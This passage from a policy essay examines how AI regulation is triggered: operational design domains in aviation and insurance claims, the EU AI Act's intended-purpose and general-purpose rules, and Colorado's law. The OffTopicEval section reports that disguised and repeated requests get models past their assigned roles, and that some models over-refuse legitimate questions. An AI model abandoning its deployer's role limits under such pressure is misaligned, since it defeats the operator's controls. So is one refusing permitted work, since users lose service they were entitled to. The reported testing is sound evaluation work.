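### Aviation, recorded data and probabilities

Aviation has gone further towards making such declarations compulsory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that an AI system does its job safely and dependably in the operational domain its developer has declared. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for its machine-learning part. For a landing aid, the operational domain might be a set of airports and weather conditions, and the ODD might be the range of camera images the neural network must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance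 on defining either, and proposes a standard table for defining them.

In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to build these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Here too, the ODD does not trigger regulation, because aircraft and their equipment already need approval. The agency can therefore demand an ODD from a manufacturer that would have had to apply anyway.

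Experts find an ODD hard to write when conditions interact, as an aircraft's landing speed does with the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derived one from recordings instead. They treat each recorded situation as a point surrounded by a zone of influence that fades with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the influence of recorded point i on a new situation x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score is

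α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

Two points that each have an influence of 0.5 give a score of 0.75. A situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using recordings they had held back. Because the score falls gradually, a monitor could warn the operator before the system reaches the boundary.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew, using about 622,000 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 386,000 for horizontal ones. More than 99 per cent of the test situations that the method accepted were truly inside the domain. At the chosen threshold, however, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid situations for vertical manoeuvres and 46 per cent for horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts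 of the domain. A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe, so it will count a dangerous situation as inside the domain if it appears in the recordings.

An ODD can also state how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock, whose example of cats and dogs showed why this matters for testing, asks engineers to specify how common each condition is on its own and how conditions depend on one another, as temperature does on the season. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities, which testers can use to draw a representative sample and decide when they have tested enough. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar weights to a language model's domains and tasks. Lacking records of real use, it bases the weights on the sizes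 of standard test sets. A company with a year of customer messages could estimate the weights from those instead.

### An ODD for insurance claims

Claims handling is one of the 52 financial use cases, but the draft gives no worked example of it. Suppose an Irish insurer uses a language model to read household water damage claims and recommend whether to pay them. A short ODD for this system, with invented limits, might look like this.

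| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | How the system can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Home insurance sold in Ireland | Motor, travel or business cover; other countries | Policy record |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 | Anything higher | Claim form and repair quotes |
| Cause | Burst pipes and leaking appliances | River floods, subsidence, fire | Claim form and text classifier |
| People | Policyholders claiming for their own loss | Injuries and claims by third parties | Text classifier |
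| Language | Typed English | Other languages, handwriting | Language detector and file type |
| Actions | Read the file and draft a recommendation | Pay, refuse or write to the claimant | The model has no tools for these |
| Review | A claims handler decides every case | No handler available | Work queue |

A policyholder reports that a washing machine leaked and ruined €1,800 of flooring. Ordinary code checks the policy and the amount before the model receives anything. A classifier trained on past claims then checks the text for the cause and the people involved. The model, which is instructed to report anything that looks out of place, drafts a recommendation, and a claims handler decides the claim.

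Suppose the last paragraph of the claim mentions that a lodger slipped on the wet floor, broke a wrist and has hired a solicitor. The policy and the amount are unchanged, so the claim passes the code's checks. The classifier has to recognise the third party's injury. If it doesn't, the model may still detect it, and if the model misses it too, only the handler is left to catch it.

When one of them does notice, the system should stop without paying or refusing the claim, keep the file, and pass it to a liability specialist with the reason attached. This is the closest equivalent to a vehicle parking safely. Stopping can cause harm here too, since a family without a usable kitchen cannot wait indefinitely, so the ODD should set a deadline for the specialist to take over.

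The system can hand over only part of a claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. Software first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules of the building. It then uses sensor data to check whether current conditions lie inside the ODD, which includes permissions and privacy as well as physical surroundings. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit and allows the others. Similarly, the insurer's model could finish the flooring part of the claim and hand over only the injury.

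*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably language models refuse requests outside their assigned role. It gave models instructions for 21 roles, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments, then sent them suitable questions, unrelated exam questions, and exam questions that another model had rewritten to look relevant. Llama 3.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, accepted 99.6 per cent of the suitable questions but refused only 4.2 per cent of the rewritten exam questions. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8 per cent and refused 95.2 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94.8 per cent and refused 99.2 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the trade-off between refusing suitable questions and accepting unsuitable ones remains.

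If the insurer received 10,000 messages a month and 200 were disguised requests from outside the domain, a system with Claude's error rates would let through about 10 of the 200 and wrongly turn away about 19 valid messages. A system with Gemini's rates would let through about 2 and wrongly turn away more than 500. The insurer might prefer either, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is. An ODD for a language model should therefore state how many errors of each kind are acceptable, as well as the domain's boundary.

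### The cost of assessing every use

Separate assessments multiply quickly. Assessing 52 use cases for five kinds of customer in ten jurisdictions would take 2,600 assessments, and a claim that lapses after a month would need renewing every month. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform.

They propose reducing the work of profiling agents by varying its depth and sharing some of it. An institution can compile a basic profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests, and reserve independent testing for riskier agents. Where many agents run on one platform, the platform can have its own profile, which limits what any of them may do and which each agent's profile relies on. However, a fault in the platform's controls undermines every profile that depends on them. The approach also suits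 a bank better than a small recruitment firm, which would need its software vendor to do most of the work.

Trail of Bits put the burden of proof on industry. It argued that costs should be weighed against safety only if it is possible to show that a measure's cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and in 2023 AI developers had offered no evidence of what accountability would cost. The best response to concerns about cost is probably to assess fewer uses. A law could require the full assessment only where mistakes would be grave, though this again raises the question of who decides which uses those are.

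### Boundaries in language

No instrument can measure how closely a sentence relates to water damage in the way a sensor measures rainfall. A single message can also begin as a routine claim, turn into a complaint and end with a threat to sue. Engineers can respond by defining as much of the boundary as possible through conditions that don't require interpreting language. In the claims example, ordinary code can check the policy, the amount, the permitted actions and whether a handler is present. For the rest, engineers need a detector with known error rates. A car relies on the same kind of detector when it estimates visibility from a camera image.

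In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) treat the ODD as a first step for any responsible AI system. They want a system to warn its user, or decline to answer, when an input is unlike its training data. This is feasible for a claims model because most legitimate claims resemble one another. A general assistant receives recipes, legal questions and computer code, so an unusual message doesn't indicate a problem.

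The difficulty partly reflects a difference in aims. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) cites George Pappas, an engineer who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject. Pappas said that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to make it safe, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. Restricting a general model to a narrow ODD therefore removes some of what makes it worth buying.

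### What the model has learned

Ryan and McDermid raised a deeper objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024). People describe a domain in terms such as fog and road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may have no name. They give the example of a piece of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. They argue that a more detailed description and more training data will close only some of the gaps and may create false confidence.

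*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes a related distinction between the ODD and the approximation of it that developers build from data. A Chinese road sign is outside the ODD of a car made for Europe, while a rare European sign that was missing from the training data would be inside the ODD but unfamiliar to the model. Similarly, the claims model could read most typed English well but do poorly on claims that people dictate to their phones, which arrive without punctuation and which the table above also counts as typed English.

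Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, then designing safeguards for the gaps. They admit they do not know how feasible this is, and each retraining could move the gaps. Deriving the ODD from recordings does not solve the problem either, because people still choose which quantities to record. For now, the insurer's best course is to treat its ODD as a hypothesis about the model. Staff can check a random sample of decisions from inside the domain and look for clusters of errors that no condition in the table explains. The written ODD would still help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

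### Users who leave the domain

People will also use a system for tasks its makers never intended, and persistence can help them do so. Lei and colleagues found that once Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had accepted one disguised request, its refusal rate for others fell from 69 to 3 per cent. Adding a reminder of the model's instructions to each message raised Llama's refusals of disguised requests across all roles from 4 to 85 per cent, but it made another model, Gemma 3, reject most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

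Limiting what the system can do is more dependable than relying on its judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes agents that have tools only for their own task. An airline's agent, for example, can look up a ticket or issue a refund but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. A claimant who talks the insurer's model into writing a sonnet wastes a little computing power, but cannot get it to make a payment because it has no means of paying. A false story could still lead to a bad recommendation.

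Restricting a general chatbot's tools does not stop an employer from using it to rank job applicants, because the employer only needs to paste in text. The provider has declared no operating domain that software could enforce, so the provider's responsibility has to depend on something else, such as what it said the product was for.

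## Intended use as the legal trigger

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. Providers must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight before selling a high-risk system.

Article 3(12) of the act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. A regulator determines that purpose from the instructions, the sales material, the provider's other statements and the technical documentation, so a provider cannot rely on a narrow manual if its sales material describes broader uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

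An operational design domain (ODD) also states conditions of use, but in a form that someone can test. Suppose the vendor of the hiring classifier writes that it "helps recruiters shortlist applicants for office jobs". That sentence is enough to settle the product's legal category. An ODD would also have to state which languages and file types the classifier can read, which jobs the vendor has tested it for, and how the software will detect an application outside those limits. Article 3(12) does not require this detail, nor does it require the classifier to detect when a manager starts using it to choose whom to dismiss.

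Vague wording also matters more here than in vehicle law. A robotaxi needs approval however its maker defines its ODD, whereas the classifier's intended purpose determines whether its vendor has any high-risk duties. The advantage of an intended-purpose test is that the vendor and the regulator can apply it before release by reading documents, without running an experiment.

### Two routes to high-risk status

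The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status, one based on the product and one on the use. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the European safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, includes AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples.

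The use route depends on Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. For example, the list includes scoring an individual's creditworthiness but not assessing a company's balance sheet. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the hiring classifier is high-risk regardless of its benchmark scores or the computing power used to train it.

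In July 2026 the EU narrowed the product route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The failure test does not depend on anyone's intentions. If a frozen picture could injure a patient, a surgical robot's camera software would be a safety component even if the manufacturer described it as a convenience.

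No provider owes these duties yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. Parliament and the Council moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Because nobody has enforced the EU's trigger, any judgement of how well it works rests on its wording.

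Even after December 2027, a system that was already on the market will be exempt from the duties until its provider significantly changes the design. Parliament and the Council applied this exemption to the type and model, not the individual copy. A vendor that sells its hiring classifier to one employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to others after the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Whether a system used by private employers loses the exemption will depend largely on how big an update must be before an authority considers it significant.

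### The exemption for minor tasks

A system can have a purpose listed in Annex III and still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
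|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group the pupil wants to enter | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking old benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
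| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws and guidelines that an official will need | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

Small differences in intended use can change how a system is classified. The Commission considers software exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has supplied. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job.

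The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Most software that assesses job applicants does this, so little of it could use the exemption.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's category either. The Commission considers that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a provider cannot take a ranking tool out of the high-risk group by requiring a recruiter to approve its list. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. In California, by contrast, assigning supervision to a human kept Tesla outside the permit rules for a time.

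Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. A provider that claims it must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Providers do not separately test how much harm the system might do. The Commission accepts that an exempt system may still pose some risk, so the four conditions are themselves proxies for risk.

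### When someone changes the purpose

Because customers can put a product to a new use, the act also allows a provider's duties to pass to others. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes them on if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

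The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments require it to supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

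It seems fair that a provider should not have to support a use it ruled out, but whoever adopts that use may then have duties they cannot perform. For example, an employer who turns a chatbot into a hiring tool would have to document how the tool works without having seen the training data or the provider's test results.

### The chatbot and the hundred applications

DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a customer could use them for anything. Under its draft guidelines, the Commission will presume that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples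 or marketing promote it.

The imagined chatbot's provider has never mentioned recruitment, but under the draft, failing to rule out that use counts towards a high-risk classification. A chatbot can easily compare CVs, and anyone could foresee that an employer would ask it to. The chatbot would therefore be high-risk even if most customers only wanted help with emails. The same reasoning would extend to marking exams and scoring borrowers, so the provider might have to prove compliance in several areas.

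Most providers would presumably prefer to exclude these uses. If the chatbot's provider did so clearly in its contracts, advertising and documentation, the chatbot would no longer be high-risk by default. An employer who pasted in a hundred applications and asked for the ten best would then arguably have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and legally become its provider. This is uncertain because the employer has not altered the software and may have used it this way for only an afternoon. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

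Neither party could rely on the exemption for minor tasks. The Commission treats ranking candidates as evaluation even when a recruiter makes the final choice, because the ranking need only appreciably influence the process. Picking out the most suitable applicants would also normally be profiling.

The employer also could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing up the work. Suppose it used three AI agents, one to copy facts from the applications into a table, another to compare those facts with the job description, and a third to draft invitations. Copying facts would be a narrow procedural task by itself, but the European Commission would treat the three agents as a single system because their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. None of them would qualify for the exemption. An agent that only booked interview rooms could remain outside that system if it was separable and did not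 affect who was invited.

The draft guidelines could still change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, and consulted on them until 23 July. It appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. In September its online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred readers to the draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to finish by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act.

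### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado regulates AI systems based on the decisions they affect. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

Colorado's new AI law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists the areas as education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if its effect is more than trivial, for instance because it ranks or scores the candidates. This threshold is apparently much lower than the one in New York City's hiring law.

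According to 葉, deployers must notify people before using such technology. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and to tell the person how to ask for a meaningful human review. An employer in Denver who had a chatbot rank applicants would probably have these duties whatever the provider had advertised. But the law excludes some natural-language tools, so whether the duties apply may depend on how widely the state reads that exclusion.

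Intended use also affects the developer's liability. If somebody sues over discrimination, the developer and deployer share responsibility according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended. The chatbot's provider would therefore have a good defence if it had never offered the product for hiring.

The main dispute is over how much influence counts as material. The attorney general's office asked for comments on a lower and a higher standard, and issued revised draft rules in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules on presuming material influence should be narrower. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

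Early enforcement will probably be light. Individuals cannot sue under the law itself, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier act in court. Six weeks later, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the compliance deadline.

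### The argument for regulating use

The case for regulating by intended use starts from Khlaaf's point that a system's risk depends on where people use it. The European Commission says recruitment should be regulated because it is the main way into the labour market and because employers have far more power and information than applicants. Both reasons would still apply if the software were a simple formula.

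Small models can therefore do serious harm. Suppose a vendor trains a hiring classifier on an ordinary office computer and sells it to 500 employers, each of which receives 400 applications a year. If it wrongly rules out 1 per cent of applicants, 2,000 people a year lose a chance of a job. The damage is worse if the errors fall mainly on one group, such as applicants with disabilities, because the same people may be screened by the same classifier wherever they apply. A trigger based on training compute would miss this product. On this evidence, "context, not compute" is a sound principle for harms from decisions about people, though context may not account for every harm.

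Regulating by intended use also exempts much harmless software. A company that makes a powerful system for restoring old films has no reason to fill in forms designed for hiring tools. The Commission likewise argues that its short list of uses avoids burdening most systems, even within the eight areas.

Sector regulators already understand many of the settings where AI is used. An inspector who knows industrial presses can judge whether a faulty sensor might lead to a crushed hand. Parliament and the Council acted on this reasoning in 2026 when they moved machinery from the AI Act's main requirements to machinery safety law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already regulated this way, so the robotaxi's main duties come from vehicle law.

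The argument from expertise is weaker for the uses in Annex III. Recruitment has no counterpart to an aviation agency with decades of experience certifying equipment. Equality bodies know discrimination law, and the amended act lets them obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. They may still need help to tell whether a model's errors come from its training data or from the way an employer uses it.

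### Writing a product out of scope

The company being regulated states its system's intended purpose, and it has an interest in what that statement says. The act limits the company's freedom to choose the purpose by counting advertisements as evidence. The draft guidelines would limit it further by presuming that a general product is intended for high-risk uses unless the company clearly excludes them. Both are improvements on New York's law, which gave outsiders no way to check how employers had classified their own tools.

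They do not close the gap completely. A provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks has to document its reasoning and register the product. Article 6 imposes no such duty on a provider whose stated purpose falls outside Annex III, so that route leaves less of a record. A company could sell a "document comparison assistant" to recruitment agencies, keep CVs out of its brochures and leave customers to see for themselves that the product can compare them. An inspector who found out could argue that the company's overall presentation promoted the product for hiring, but would first need a reason to examine it.

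A provider can exclude a use in good faith. The chatbot's provider would lose sales if it turned recruiters away, and it could block requests to rank applicants. An exclusion deserves suspicion when the provider gives up no sales and does nothing to enforce it. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers could estimate how many requests involve ranking candidates, and a regulator could ask for the figure. If thousands of employers were ignoring the exclusion each week, it would be hard to believe the provider's claim that the chatbot is not intended for that use.

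Colorado's approach avoids much of this problem because a deployer's duties depend on what it actually does. But the regulator has to find out what happened inside each employer's hiring process, as New York's regulator had to, whereas European officials can begin with a website and a manual. Neither method helps applicants who never suspect that software was involved, unless the employer obeys the duty to tell them.

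### Lists that fall behind

A list of uses can include only what legislators thought of. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add to it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that normally takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. But Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a use outside them requires a new law. A companion chatbot for teenagers fits none of the eight. Colorado's list of consequential decisions does not cover it either, and the state has passed a separate law, HB 26-1263, on conversational AI services.

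"Nudification" applications, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images, show how long an omission can last. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 without a specific ban on them. Parliament and the Council added one in July 2026, citing the spread of such systems since the act's adoption. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the act came into force.

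Broad wording can reduce the delay. The Commission interprets "recruitment or selection" by function and treats the activities named in the act as examples, so the category includes a camera system that tests the eyesight of would-be airline pilots. A new kind of hiring tool would probably be covered as soon as it appeared. The delay is longest when a new product creates a new kind of harm, which is also when regulators have the least experience.

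Drawing the boundaries by use also produces some odd results. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so the Commission would not class the system as a high-risk law enforcement tool. If the police delegated similar work to the firm, the system could be high-risk, though a client it wrongly flagged might notice little difference between the two cases.

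### Dangers without a declared use

Some harms do not depend on what a provider intends. The biological design model's declared purpose is to propose useful proteins, which Annex III does not list, and a customer who wants to use the model to design a toxin is unlikely to disclose that.

The unreleased frontier model is even further from meeting the trigger. Its developer's in-house use may count as putting it into service, but writing code and running experiments are not on the list of high-risk uses. A thief could copy the model before anyone had decided what purpose to sell it for.

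Legislators can look beyond a system's intended use, as the nudification ban shows. The amended Article 5 prohibits a provider from marketing a system whose purpose is to make nudified images. It also prohibits marketing a general image system if its design or abilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions, such as filters or training the model to refuse. This applies even if the provider disclaims that use.

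The same approach would be harder to apply to the biological model. An official can see what is wrong with an image, but recognising a dangerous protein sequence may take an expert and a laboratory. Deciding whether such an output is foreseeable also requires finding out what the model can do. The EU already has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply before anyone has chosen a use.

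## Breadth of tasks as the trigger

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still debating that draft, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT does not fit neatly into risk categories based on purpose, because it is by definition not limited to one purpose.

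The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI systems. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, said that Parliament wanted duties along the whole chain from developer to finished product. A developer would then check early for problems such as language bias, whatever its customers later built. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the treatment of these systems became one of the most disputed parts of the act, and negotiators settled it in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. They kept the rules on high-risk uses and added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which apply because of the breadth of tasks a model can perform.

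According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties require a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The most advanced models, identified by a higher compute threshold, face stricter duties. Unlike the duties for high-risk systems, these already apply. They took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

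### The definition and the number behind it

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model. A company could avoid the high-risk rules by advertising a general model as a cooking assistant, but the model would still count as general-purpose.

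The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This may exempt the imagined frontier model, which nobody outside its developer has used. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights, but using the model to write code for the next one may not qualify.

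Article 3(63) does not state how many tasks count as a wide range or how well a model must perform them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible and offer an "indicative criterion" instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and brings a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

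The compute figure is based on a passage in the act's preamble that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. For many language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The European Commission applied this formula to several real models without naming them. One had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³, above it. The smaller model is therefore presumed to be general and the larger one is not, because the smaller one's developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

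Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The European Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It based the change on its view of whom the act should cover rather than any new finding about when models become general.

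A model below the compute threshold still meets the definition if it is exceptionally general, and a model above it does not if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give examples of narrow models that fall outside the definition even though they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Does it meet the indicative criterion? | Why it is outside the definition |
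|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Narrow set of tasks |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | Narrow set of tasks |
| Generates songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | Narrow set of tasks |
| Plays chess or video games | No, wrong kind of output | Narrow set of tasks |
| Models the weather | No, wrong kind of output | Narrow set of tasks |

The first three models show the limits of the criterion. Their compute and output suggest that they are general, but somebody still has to decide how wide their range of tasks is, a judgement the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. It still saves effort in ordinary cases, since few people would dispute that a large chatbot is general.

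### The case for regulating breadth

The case for this trigger is that nobody can list all of a general model's uses in advance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such models to a Swiss army knife. They cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models, from writing emails to inventing recipes. A trigger based on breadth avoids the gaps in a list such as Annex III because it applies before anyone has chosen a use.

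A flaw in a general model can also spread to many products. Suppose 300 companies build on a model that reads every date in the American order, so that 04/05, meant as 4 May, becomes 5 April. A clinic's software books patients for the wrong day, and an insurer's system rejects valid policies as expired. Each company might take months to trace the fault, and 300 separate repairs would cost far more than one correction to the model.

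The provider is usually in the best position to make that correction. Even critics of the trigger accept part of this argument. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a few providers control the core components everyone else depends on, and say these providers should not escape responsibility for downstream harm.

The argument is weaker when a customer causes the fault. Wang and colleagues point out that once a customer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes), nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the customer's changes. A court would have to work out who changed what. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the duties usually stay with the original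 provider even when the customer's training introduced the problem.

### The objection that general models have no common purpose

Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider general-purpose AI a poor target for regulation. Their argument starts with narrower tools used for hiring, credit scoring and screening tenants. These tools all help organisations make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability wherever they are used. Legislators want much the same thing from all of them and can therefore write common rules.

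A general model can screen tenants, but it can also write a children's story, draft a legal brief or produce computer code. The story may be unsuitable for children, the brief may cite invented cases and the code may have security holes. A rule for the model as a whole would have to ignore the details that make each use risky. The features common to every use are mostly technical, such as the model's size or training compute, and reveal little about any particular harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

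Like Khlaaf, they doubt that anyone can properly test a model with no defined use. An evaluator has to test broad abilities such as reasoning instead, and the results may be a poor guide to how the model performs in a particular job.

The EU's basic duties are shallow. A document describing a model will not stop a hiring tool built on it from discriminating. But general models raise some concerns that are the same for every use. A developer that copies protected books for training does so before anyone has decided what the model is for, so a copyright duty makes sense for all general models. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model needs information that only the model's provider has. Light duties suit a rough trigger, as Heim and Koessler advised for crude proxies. The objection would be much stronger if legislators used breadth alone to require fairness tests or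 approval before release.

Wang and colleagues do not reject technical triggers altogether. They would allow regulators to use technical proxies if three conditions are met:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it may do.

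Their model for the first condition is nuclear safety. Contamination from a reactor accident can be irreversible, so regulators control materials and plants instead of waiting for harm. Their example for the second is a rule requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people, because anyone can make such images quickly and cheaply, and they are hard to remove once they spread. For the third, they cite facial recognition, whose use some American states and cities have banned after judging that the danger outweighs the benefit.

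The conditions reflect a concern about evasion. According to Wang and colleagues, the EU's rules on genetically modified crops applied to one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter plants' genes at random and may be no safer.

Breadth meets these conditions for some risks and not for others. Discrimination in hiring would fail the first condition, since Colorado and the EU have both written rules about hiring itself. Help with building a biological weapon might meet them, because a regulator would need to act before seeing how people use the model. The conditions determine when a technical trigger is acceptable but not which one to choose, so legislators would still have to show that breadth, rather than skill in biology, makes the model dangerous.

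### Rules for a tool with many functions

Coglianese and Crum agree that a general model's uses are too varied for a single set of detailed rules. Rules for knives vary by setting. Airlines keep knives out of cabins, hospitals count scalpels after an operation, and youth camps set a minimum age for carving. Coglianese and Crum expect AI to need a similar mixture of rules and regulators.

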